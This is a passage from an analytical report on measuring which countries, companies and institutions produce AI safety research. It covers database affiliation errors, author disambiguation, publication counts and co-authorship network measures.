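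Databases sometimes assign authors who list no affiliation to the wrong country. Jeppsson (2026), in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council)*, reported that Oldham Council, a local authority in the north of England, appeared in OpenAlex to be one of the world's leading institutions for research on thin films. SSRN, a preprint server popular in law and social science, enters "Independent - affiliation not provided to SSRN" when authors leave the field blank, and OpenAlex had matched this phrase to the council. Jeppsson counted about 400,000 links between authors and works under the council's name. Another user found a few genuine links, to a social worker who had worked there. OpenAlex introduced its current matcher six months after the report, so maps made before then that used its British totals are most at risk. The error probably affects papers on AI policy more than technical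 ones because more policy papers appear on SSRN.

Here is how the credit for the four-author paper could change if the database matched Clarke to Google's American entry, took only Kavita's first address and found no country for Nowak:

| Country | Where the authors work | What the database shows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.375 | 0 |
| China | 0.25 | 0.25 |
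| Poland | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.25 |

Britain should have the largest share of the paper, but the database gives it none. The database also records only one of the paper's six links between countries, the one between the United States and China. None of the three errors is unusual, and an analyst who saw only the finished row would have no reason to suspect them.

### Deciding who wrote what

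To count researchers rather than papers, a database has to group papers by person, a task called *author disambiguation*. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists the six kinds of evidence it uses: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and, where available, an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. If a name is too short to resolve, OpenAlex assigns the record to a single "NULL author", so a head count misses that person.

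Software can merge several people into one profile or split one person across several. If three people called Wei Zhang share a profile, the count of researchers is two too low. If one of them works in Boston and the other two in China, the profile may also show a move from China to Boston that never happened. Splitting raises the count and can hide a real move when the papers from before and after it are in separate profiles.

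Chinese names are especially hard to tell apart when written in pinyin, the standard romanised spelling. Pinyin on a paper normally omits tones, and many characters share a spelling, so different Chinese names can look identical. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested the accuracy of author profiles from OpenAlex and from Clarivate, the company that owns Web of Science. They chose 900 authors from each of China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. These were scientists in several fields, not AI safety researchers. Zhao and Chen used language models with web search to establish which papers each person had written, then compared the results with both sets of profiles.

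| Error | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarivate: people with several IDs | 147 | 104 | 104 |
| Clarivate: people with no ID | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Clarivate: IDs shared by several people | 40 | 5 | 171 |
| OpenAlex: people with several IDs | 87 | 54 | not given |
| OpenAlex: people with no ID | 72 | 108 | not given |

OpenAlex and Clarivate both split Chinese authors across several IDs more often than American authors, and Clarivate also more often merged them with other people under one ID. But Clarivate's merged IDs were most common among Europeans, which the romanization of Chinese names into pinyin can't explain, and OpenAlex failed to find an ID for more American authors than Chinese ones.

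The sample probably exaggerates the errors. Zhao and Chen started with names that appeared with two or three email addresses, which are harder than average, and filled the remaining places with easier cases. They found 523 such authors in China and 241 in the United States, so the Chinese group may contain more difficult names. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size would not apply to a list of AI safety authors. In information science and electronics, the study's nearest field to AI, OpenAlex's recall was above 90% in all three regions.

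The net effect on China's head count could go either way, since merging different researchers into one profile lowers the count and splitting one researcher across several profiles raises it. Data on individual careers are less reliable than the head count. The 2025 review *OpenAlex* reports that it is common to find profiles with dozens of affiliations, many of which the author never had.

Each ORCID identifier belongs to one person, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because many researchers have no identifier and the records contain mistakes. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, reported that importing ORCID data had linked another 56 million author entries to an identifier but had also introduced new errors. An ORCID profile shows that a person wrote a paper, but not which of the listed authors she is. OpenAlex warns that it can still merge two people with different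 ORCIDs if their names, institutions and co-authors are similar enough.

Better software may help, including algorithms designed for Chinese names (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*). OpenAlex planned a complete rewrite of its own system for the first quarter of 2026, but in May *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) reported a profile that seemed to combine an author called Miaosen Pang with a biomedical researcher, and that carried somebody else's ORCID.

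Hand checks are more realistic for AI safety than for science as a whole because most safety corpora have only a few thousand papers. A checker can compare the most common names with personal websites and CVs, but she needs to work out which part of a record is wrong before changing it. According to OpenAlex's *AI curation guide*, about four in five complaints about a wrong institution on a profile stem from a paper attached to the wrong person. Changing the institution in those cases would damage a correct record.

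### Papers that the databases lack

A perfect affiliation is no use if the paper isn't in the database. Safety researchers publish heavily at conferences and on preprint servers, which databases treat differently:

| Database | Conference papers | Preprints | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Included, with uneven coverage | Included | Many, but weak on Chinese journals |
| Scopus | Selected proceedings | Mainly on author profiles | Normally requires an English abstract |
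| Web of Science | In a separate index | In a separate index | Mostly English |
| Dimensions | Included | Included | Many |
| ETO's merged corpus | Whatever its five sources hold | Included, with arXiv as a direct source | Many, but safety labels need English text |

A database with broad coverage can still have large gaps in particular venues. Lovakov and Sterligov found 2,022 items from 2020 to 2025 in Scopus for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading journal in the field, but only 91 in OpenAlex. Some of the missing papers may be in OpenAlex as preprints, which aren't counted in the journal's total. Before selecting papers by venue, comparing the database's total with the venue's own list of contents takes a few minutes and would expose a gap this large.

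Coverage of Chinese-language research is much thinner. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a Chinese database, across 1,987 core Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex included 734 of them, or 37%. It had 1.5 million articles from those 734 journals, about 24% of Wanfang's 6.5 million. Its share of articles from all the core journals must be lower still. In "industrial technology", the category of the Chinese library classification that includes computing, OpenAlex had 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in them.

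The articles that OpenAlex does include often have incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues found affiliation text for 68% and a linked institution for only 44%. Many records came from the English version of a Chinese platform and listed only the first author, so any co-authorship links were missing. OpenAlex also labelled 92% of the articles as English, so a study that used those labels to count Chinese-language papers would have missed most of them. OpenAlex has since improved its language detection.

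All of this lowers China's total, but perhaps not by much for technical safety research, where Toner and Acharya found no new clusters when they searched in Chinese. The undercount is probably larger for work on policy, standards and network security, which has a domestic audience. The remedy is to search a Chinese database as well, but outsiders may find that difficult. Zhang and colleagues had full access to Wanfang's data because one of them worked there.

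Incomplete records also affect countries other than China. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked a small sample of African papers by hand. At least one institution was missing for six papers in OpenAlex and for six in Web of Science, while Scopus recorded all the institutions.

OpenAlex omits safety papers that companies post only on their own websites, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work, including research blog posts, from the companies' sites. They didn't do the same for Meta and acknowledge that they probably underestimated companies' impact. But a map that included Anthropic's blog posts and not those of Chinese developers would widen the American lead by counting blog posts as publications in only one country.

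Posts on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, where much early alignment research appears, are even harder to place because they normally have no affiliation line and some authors use pseudonyms. Leaving these posts out probably understates how much research comes from the United States and Britain, where many of the forums' contributors work, and from independent researchers everywhere. An analyst can trace some contributors by hand, but this favours people who are already well known.

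### Publication delay

The newest years in any database are incomplete. ETO warns that the most recent two years of its corpus may lack a significant share of papers because its sources take time to add them, so at the end of 2026 the last reasonably safe year to use is 2024. A paper may also appear months after its authors finish the research, by which time some may have changed jobs.

Databases can date the same paper differently. OpenAlex generally uses the earliest date, often the date the paper went online, while Scopus uses the date of the journal issue. A paper that went online in December 2025 and appeared in a March 2026 issue would be dated 2025 in OpenAlex and 2026 in Scopus. When Zhao and Chen compared 463 papers in OpenAlex with Clarivate's records, the year differed for 162. They treat these as errors in OpenAlex, but different dating rules may explain some of them.

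Delay puts newcomers at a disadvantage because their output is growing faster than other countries'. Suppose country A publishes 100 safety papers every year, while country B publishes 25 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 100 in 2026. A map that stops at 2024 shows A with four times B's output, even though the two publish equally by 2026. Preprints can fill in the last two years if researchers in both countries post them equally often.

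## Publication counts: which countries produce AI safety papers

The United States ranks first in both international counts below. In one, it leads China by less than two to one, and Britain ranks fourth. In the other, it leads China by more than four to one, and Britain ranks second.

ETO published the larger count in an online dashboard called the Research Almanac. It found that annual output in its corpus of about 45,000 articles grew 312% between 2018 and 2023. American organisations had authors on 30% of the articles, Chinese organisations on 12% and European organisations on 18%. Among the most cited tenth of each year's articles, the shares were 44% American, 18% Chinese and 17% European. These are whole counts, so an article with authors in two countries counts fully for both.

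The Almanac has since moved forward a year. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced data for 2019 to 2024, and the dashboard's page on the topic, *AI safety*, gives these figures for the ten leading countries:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
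| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | under 100 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 | under 100 |

The American articles make up 21% of the total and the Chinese ones 12%, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. That is probably just under 3% of AI research, because ETO also reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of the field.

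### Did the American share really halve?

The American share was 40% two releases ago, in the data that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* described in 2024, and 30% in the previous release. Europe's share fell only from 19% to 18% between those two releases, and China's has stayed at 12% throughout.

| Period | Articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of most cited | Chinese share of most cited | US articles per Chinese article |
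|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% | 1.7 |

A real change can't explain all of this, because the two releases cover mostly the same years. The latest update dropped 2018 and added 2024. The previous release had about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), while the new one has 11,829. If ETO had changed only the dates, American authors would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the new release shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

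ETO must therefore have revised its older data, either by removing American affiliations from some articles or by removing the articles themselves. This is consistent with the announcement, which mentions "more accurate author-affiliation metadata", and with the change in Google's rank among organisations. Google came first in the 2018–2023 release but is no higher than seventh in the new one, and one year's articles could hardly have caused that fall.

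The update before that also looks suspicious. It added 15,000 articles to the total but only about 1,500 to the American count, even though American authors supposedly wrote 30% to 40% of the field's articles at the time.

Missing countries are a second problem, and they seem to have become more common. In the new release, the ten leading countries add up to only 57% of all articles, even though whole counting includes some articles twice. Japan is tenth with 931 articles. To account for the other 24,500, at least 26 more countries would each have to publish as much as Japan. It is far more likely that ETO has no country for a large part of its corpus. ETO keeps such articles in the worldwide total but can't credit them to anyone, which lowers every country's share:

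reported share = share of articles with a known country × proportion of articles with a known country

For example, if ETO knew the country for 60% of articles and American authors were on 35% of those, it would report an American share of 21%. Deleting wrong affiliations without finding the right ones would make the data more accurate but lower the reported shares. The gaps Jahn found in OpenAlex's recent affiliations may also have contributed.

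Comparing the United States directly with China avoids most of this problem, as long as affiliations go missing equally often in both countries. The ratio of American to Chinese articles fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the three releases. The growth rates in the newest release all come from one version of the data, so we can use them to estimate how much of that fall is real. If each country grew at a steady rate, the United States went from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. Extending the same rates back to 2017 gives a ratio of 2.6 for the first period and 2.1 for the second. On this estimate, slightly more than half of the fall from 3.3 to 1.7 reflects faster growth in China, and the rest comes from revised data. The split is rough because neither country is likely to have grown at a constant rate.

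The same estimate suggests that in 2024 the United States published only about 1.2 times as many safety articles as China. The American lead is larger in the six-year total because that includes years when China published little. India may have moved into third place by 2024, with about 1,000 articles to Germany's 640 and Britain's 590. These comparisons depend on ETO's classifier being equally accurate for each country.

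### Where the most cited papers come from

The American share is higher among the most cited articles than among all articles, 44% against 30% in the 2018–2023 data. ETO describes this as a persistent American advantage, which is true relative to most countries, but China's share is also higher among the most cited articles, 18% against 12%. In the newest data, American and Chinese safety articles are about equally likely to be in the most cited tenth of their year, at 13.9% and 13.5%.

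Both countries are well above 10%, probably in part because articles with no recorded country receive fewer citations. The ten leading countries add up to 74% of the most cited articles, compared with 57% of all articles, so the records for well-known papers are evidently more complete. Better record-keeping therefore explains some of a country's apparent strength among highly cited papers.

Differences between other countries are larger. About 19% of Australia's safety articles are in the most cited tenth, compared with 13% of Britain's, 10% of Germany's and 4% of India's. Singapore isn't among the ten largest producers, but it has 165 highly cited articles, which is more than India or Italy has and at least 17% of Singapore's output. A foundation would rank India far above Singapore if it looked only at volume, but below it if it looked only at citations.

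Average citations give a different impression, with 48 per article for the United States and 36 for China. Some of the gap comes from the age of the articles. If growth were steady, about 55% of China's articles would date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of American ones, and newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The most-cited-tenth measure is fairer because it compares papers only with others from the same year. Neither measures skill directly, since survey articles and datasets tend to attract many citations, while a careful test of one company's model may attract few.

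The American lead in safety research doesn't extend to AI as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts China ahead in AI publications and citations, and finds that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. ETO's *The state of global AI research* has the United States ahead among highly cited AI articles, but only by 36% to 31%. The newest Almanac release offers the best comparison because it uses the same data for every topic. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, ETO found Chinese authors on 19% of articles and American authors on 18%. The United States therefore specialises in safety relative to China, whatever the exact ratio, though safety remains a small part of AI research in both countries.

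### Papers that call themselves "AI safety"

Counting papers that use the field's name ranks countries differently. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus in June 2025 for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They analysed 608 documents, about 1% as many as ETO has. Of the 608, 37.3% had American authors, 18.9% British, 9.0% German and 8.1% Chinese.

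Missing countries lower the shares in ETO's data, so it's easier to compare the two sources by setting the American total to 100:

| Country | ETO, 2019–2024 | Azmi and colleagues, 1995–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
| China | 57 | 22 |
| Germany | 22 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 51 |
| India | 20 | 12 |
| Canada | 13 | 12 |
| Australia | 10 | 13 |

Germany, Canada and Australia come out about the same in the Scopus count as in ETO's, but Britain more than doubles relative to the United States, and China falls by more than half. The different periods can't explain much of this, since 82% of the Scopus documents date from 2021 or later. The search terms probably explain most of it. A Chinese engineer who publishes on attacks against image classifiers has little reason to write "AI safety" in the abstract, while an Oxford philosopher who writes about the long-term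 risks of AI would very likely use the term. The Scopus count is therefore closer to measuring who identifies with the field, and ETO's is closer to measuring who works on its problems.

The number of documents in the Scopus data rose from 86 in 2023 to 198 in 2024. Some of that increase is new research, but some may come from authors who adopted a fashionable label for work they were already doing.

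A corpus of 608 documents is also small enough for one person to alter the ranking. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie as the most productive institutions, with 25 publications each, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The most productive author, Roman Yampolskiy, works at Louisville and also has 25. Louisville's engineering school is ranked as a separate institution, with 16. Something similar probably happened in the Netherlands, which has 22 publications. Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO have 11 each, and the next two most productive authors, N. M. Aliman and L. Kester, have 11 and 10. If those two usually write together, about half of the Dutch total comes from their partnership.

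Azmi and colleagues add up the American, British and German shares and conclude that the three countries account for over 65% of the research. This overstates their share because the country table uses whole counting and the strongest co-authorship links they found are between these same three countries, so the sum counts many papers two or three times. Their finding that African countries account for about 2% of documents and Latin American countries for about 1% is less vulnerable to this problem, because double counting would only inflate those shares.

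### China's papers on frontier models

Concordia AI counts a narrower set of Chinese papers, on the safety of large models and of AI models for science. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. ETO's data imply roughly 175 Chinese safety articles a month in 2024, more than ten times as many, because ETO also includes work on smaller models and on topics such as bias.

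Concordia's limit on model size also affects which expertise its count captures. Alignment was the most common topic, while interpretability was scarce, partly because much Chinese interpretability research uses models too small to qualify. A foreign laboratory searching this corpus for interpretability researchers in China would therefore find few.

China's count may also include research done elsewhere. One of Concordia's 11 key research groups belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but Concordia left the group off its chart of locations because the researchers who had done the relevant work were in the United States. ETO might count those papers as Chinese or American, depending on how its data records ByteDance's office.

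The next full set of figures comes from a 2026 report by Concordia AI, which announced it on 14 July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Thorbecke (2026), citing the report in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, says monthly output grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the underlying counts as about 36 papers in June and 57 in April. Concordia's report names 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

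The 60% figure is imprecise because it compares two single months. Counts this small vary enough by chance that the underlying growth could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%. Conference deadlines add to the uncertainty because authors tend to post papers around them. The rise from nearly 15 papers a month in early 2024 to 57 in April 2026 is much too large to be due to chance. It is a real fourfold increase if Concordia applied the same selection rules in both reports.

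The number of key groups is a poor guide to growth because it depends heavily on the threshold for inclusion. Concordia listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, although output more than doubled in between. It had raised the threshold to three frontier-safety papers in a year by at least one senior researcher, and had counted two Tsinghua groups with the same leader as one.

### How much of the research comes from companies

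Large companies publish a small share of the papers in ETO's corpus. The ten most productive companies published 1,787 articles from 2019 to 2024, about 3% of the total. Six are American, with 1,331 articles. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together have 363, and the German engineering company Bosch has 93. ETO's table doesn't name the company in first place, but it is almost certainly Google, with 363 articles averaging 200 citations each. Microsoft follows with 326 articles and IBM with 241.

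OpenAI and Anthropic are absent from the top ten. Baidu is tenth with 76 articles, so ETO credits OpenAI and Anthropic with at most 76 each over six years. This is a poor measure of how much safety research they do, because databases miss much of what both companies publish. IBM and Bosch, by contrast, have long-established research departments that publish in conventional venues.

Collecting companies' papers directly gives a better idea of their output. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted only research relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse. Two years later, it is mainly useful as a baseline.

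Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition and fractional counting. They credited 438 safety papers to the six universities in their study and 255 to the five companies, an average of 73 per university and 51 per company. Companies therefore received 37% of the credit that went to these 11 institutions. The two totals add up to 693, well short of the 1,178 papers in the study, presumably because co-authors elsewhere received the rest of the credit. The 37% doesn't represent the whole field, because Strauss and colleagues compared leading companies with only six universities. Including other universities would lower the companies' share.

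Publication counts miss research that companies don't publish. Some companies may hold back safety work to protect trade secrets, or because describing a weakness in detail would help attackers. ETO says it cannot tell how much unpublished research exists or how it would change the figures. The counts probably understate American expertise most, because the United States has the most companies at the frontier. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data of several of their largest models. Companies that withhold these details about their models may well withhold safety results too.

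Chinese companies publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and in nine of those the result was available by the day of release. The companies made no safety disclosure for 813 models, although they may have tested them privately.

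Concordia's figures on the same question look better. According to Thorbecke, five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release in the previous year. The two findings are compatible, since a company with 50 releases needs to report safety results for only one of them to count among the five. Neither finding measures how many people at these companies work on safety, and a company that published no safety results could have a large safety team or none.

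### From papers to people

The number of researchers behind a set of papers depends on two other quantities:

researchers = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per researcher

Azmi and colleagues found an average of 3.55 authors per paper. The 608 documents they analyzed therefore have about 2,160 author credits, but fewer individual authors, because some people wrote several papers. Yampolskiy alone has 25 credits. A country's papers could come from a few prolific groups or from hundreds of people who each published once, and the count would be the same.

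AI models make paper counts a much less reliable way to estimate how many researchers a country has. Models can now write code, run experiments and draft text, so one person can finish more papers in a year. If a country's output rises by 60% and each researcher also writes 60% more, the number of researchers hasn't changed. It could even fall if senior researchers use models for work they once gave to students and assistants. Journals and conferences generally don't accept an AI system as an author, so author lists don't show how much of the work AI did.

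This affects recent figures more than older ones. ETO's data stop in 2024, when models could help with a project but rarely carry out much of it alone. The increase Concordia reports between June 2025 and April 2026 came when models could do far more, so it is weaker evidence that China gained safety researchers.

AI assistance complicates comparisons between countries because it is unlikely to raise everyone's output by the same proportion. Researchers at a leading company may have models that nobody outside can use. Language models also make it easier to write in English, which probably helps authors in China and India more than those in Britain. If a researcher who published only in Chinese starts using a model to write in English, her papers would appear in ETO's data as new output from China, even if she does the same research as before.

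Counting distinct authors solves part of the problem, because someone who writes ten papers still counts once. But AI also makes it easier for an outsider to write a first safety paper, so the number of people with at least one would grow faster than the number of specialists. Requiring several papers per person would exclude occasional authors, but AI makes any fixed requirement easier to meet. Concordia's threshold of three papers a year took more work to meet in 2024 than it does now, and some groups that have joined its list since then may have qualified without hiring anyone.

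## Co-authorship networks: who works with whom across borders

Analysts turn author lists into a *co-authorship network* to find out whom a country's researchers work with, since paper counts show only how much the country publishes. The points in the network are people, institutions or countries, and the lines between them represent co-authorship.

The invented reward-hacking study has four authors: Wei Zhang in Beijing, Emma Clarke in London, Tomasz Nowak in Kraków and Kavita in San Francisco. It adds six lines to the network, one for each pair. Suppose Kavita then writes a paper with Luc and Marie, who both work in Montreal. That paper adds three more lines. Zhang, Clarke and Nowak have never worked with Luc or Marie, so they are connected to them only through Kavita.

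*Betweenness centrality* measures how often a person is in this position. For each pair of other people, we find the shortest chain of co-authors that connects them and give a point to everyone along it. If several chains tie for shortest, each carries an equal fraction of the point:

betweenness of *v* = sum over all pairs *s*, *t* of (shortest paths between *s* and *t* that pass through *v* ÷ all shortest paths between *s* and *t*)

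Kavita scores 6 because she is the only link between each of three people on one side and each of two on the other. Everyone else scores 0. If Clarke later writes a paper with Luc, Kavita's score falls to 3.5, while Clarke's rises to 1 and Luc's to 0.5. Kavita's score would still be 6 in a database that missed that paper.

Errors in author disambiguation can distort the results more. If two people called Wei Zhang share a profile, that profile can falsely connect two separate groups of co-authors, and it may get one of the highest betweenness scores in the network. Anyone using betweenness to find the people who link China to the rest of the field should check the top names by hand.

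The physicist Mark Newman developed a fast way to calculate betweenness for large networks. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, which covers physics, biomedicine and computer science, he found that most of an author's shortest paths to other scientists run through just one or two collaborators. A single wrong or missing co-authorship link can therefore greatly change a researcher's apparent position in the network.

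### How long author lists distort a map

In April 2025, AI scientists from several countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results, and arXiv lists 88 authors. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of co-authors. This one therefore creates 3,828 pairs, as many as 638 four-author papers, though most of the 88 can't have worked closely with most of the others.

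Even the number 88 is doubtful. The arXiv list seems to include Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee twice, which would leave 86 people and 3,655 pairs. The document lists more than 100 contributors, enough for about 5,000 pairs.

Analysts usually correct for long author lists by giving each pair less weight. Newman's original weight for a paper with *n* authors is 1/(*n* − 1). He reasoned that an author divides her attention among *n* − 1 colleagues, so each joint paper should add 1 to her total, however many people wrote it. With this weight, the 3,828 pairs have a combined weight of 44.

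*What holds AI safety together?*, the study of 200 hand-picked papers, uses 1/√(*n* − 1) and calls it Newman's weighting. This is a mistake, and it makes the correction much weaker:

| Weight of each pair | Total for 2 authors | Total for 4 authors | Total for 88 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 6 | 3,828 |
| 1/√(*n* − 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 410 |
| 1/(*n* − 1) | 1 | 2 | 44 |
| 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

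The Singapore document counts for 22 times as much as a four-author paper with Newman's weight, and about 118 times as much with the square root. An analyst who wants every paper to count equally can use the last row, which divides one point among all of a paper's pairs.

None of these weights removes a line between authors, so if betweenness counts only steps, the 88 authors are all one step apart whatever the weight. A simple check is to draw the network with and without papers that have more than, say, 20 authors, and see whether the main pattern stays the same.

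Long author lists distort measures of cross-border ties most when the analyst counts pairs of people. The 2026 edition of the Singapore agenda, by Bengio and colleagues, names at least 20 people at American organisations and at least 20 at Chinese ones. It would add at least 400 US–China ties to a count of pairs of people, but only one to a count of papers by country pair.

### Allowing for the size of countries

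The United States and China have many joint papers partly because both publish so much. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) uses an index to allow for this:

IC*xy* = (C*xy* ÷ C*x*) ÷ (C*y* ÷ C*w*)

Here C*xy* is the number of papers in the field with authors in both country *x* and country *y*. C*x* is the number of international papers with an author in *x*, and C*y* is the same for *y*. C*w* is the number of international papers in the field worldwide. The first bracket is *y*'s share of *x*'s international papers, and the second is *y*'s share of all international papers in the field. The Board treats 1 as the baseline and anything higher as a preference for working together.

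Here is the calculation for two pairs of countries, with invented numbers of about the size one might find in a small field:

| | *x* = United States, *y* = China | *x* = Slovakia, *y* = Czechia |
|---|---|---|
| C*xy* | 330 | 3 |
| C*x* | 1,200 | 10 |
| C*y* | 500 | 20 |
| C*w* | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| C*xy* ÷ C*x* | 0.275 | 0.3 |
| C*y* ÷ C*w* | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Index | 1.1 | 30 |

The Board's real figures, which come from Scopus and cover all AI research from 2003 to 2022, follow a similar pattern. The United States and China wrote 13,631 articles together, more than any other pair, and each of the ten most prolific pairs includes at least one of them. Britain and Germany came eleventh with 2,166. But Slovakia and Czechia had the highest index, at 30.42, followed by Serbia and Hungary at 15.79 and the United Arab Emirates and Jordan at 15.03. Language, distance and shared history probably explain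 these scores better than anything about AI, as the Board says.

A large country can't get a high score with anyone. In the example, American authors are on 60% of all international papers, so even a country that had an American co-author on every international paper would score only 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, with the United States. Slovakia and Czechia could reach 100 with each other. A low American score is therefore weak evidence of American isolation.

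Small countries may share so few papers that a single error changes their index substantially. If one of the three Slovak–Czech papers turned out to have a wrong Slovak address, the pair's index would fall by about a quarter. Most pairs of countries have few joint papers on AI safety, so many scores in an index for the field would be similarly sensitive to single errors.

The baseline of 1 is also only approximate. Suppose there are only three countries, and each pair writes 100 papers together. No country favours either partner, but the index for every pair is (100 ÷ 200) ÷ (200 ÷ 300), or 0.75. If C*w* counts each country's participation separately, giving 600 instead of 300, the index is 1.5. Comparing pairs within one network is safer than treating a score slightly above or below 1 as meaningful.

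### Who connects safety researchers

*What holds AI safety together?* analyses 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. The study takes this as a sign of a densely connected community, but long author lists make such a group likely. The 200 papers average at least nine authors each, compared with 3.55 in the Scopus collection that Azmi and colleagues analysed.

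The students found that people who list different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most people with different affiliations changed sector in mid-career, for example from a university to a company, rather than leaving academia straight after a doctorate.

People who change jobs may connect researchers who would otherwise be separate, but differences in how many papers people have written could produce much of the same result. An author with one paper in the collection can't have different affiliations on different papers, and she will usually have a betweenness of 0, because all her co-authors are already linked to each other. Someone with eight papers has more chances to show a change of affiliation and to have a high betweenness. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed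 and wrote equally many papers.

The students also drew a network of institutions. When a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the line between them gets a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). For a given team size, this gives more weight to balanced teams. Five authors from each institution give 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities ranked well above them on *eigenvector centrality*, which is high for institutions whose partners are themselves well connected. The students call the companies insular. A paper by 30 Anthropic employees and nobody else adds to Anthropic's output but doesn't link it to another institution. "Insular" is therefore a reasonable description of how the companies publish, though co-authorship is weaker evidence about whom their staff talk to.

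Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the universities' importance. One pointed out that fellowship programmes such as MATS draw their mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could mislead, because fellows may list the university where they are enrolled. If a student at an Indian university spent a summer fellowship in Berkeley and wrote a paper with a mentor from Anthropic, the paper would then appear as a tie between an Indian university and an American company, even though both people may have been in California the whole time.

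Another commenter, josh l, suggested adding a citation network and noted that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is in the collection. The students replied that citations are harder to interpret because older papers have had longer to collect them and an author may cite a paper to attack it, whereas co-authors have publicly agreed to share the credit. They accepted that they should repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective set of papers.

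The students sorted institutions by sector, not by country. Looking up a country for each of the 363 institutions would take a few days, but the resulting map would be skewed toward English-language work, as the canon is.

Roytburg and Miller used a larger corpus, 6,442 conference papers, to ask whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They labelled each of the 20,690 authors as safety, ethics or mixed, based on keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of ties were within safety or within ethics. If authors had picked partners without regard to the label, the figure would have been about 50%.

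The 83.1% doesn't seem to include the ties of authors who work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. These three percentages fit together exactly if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) work on both subjects, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out these authors' ties or assigned each author to one side. They describe the 83.1% as ties between authors who work exclusively on one subject, which suggests that they left them out. The divide is real, but it is between specialists, who make up only about half of the network.

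The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller claim that these few brokers hold the two fields together, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because a few prolific people carry most of the paths in almost any co-authorship network. The better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

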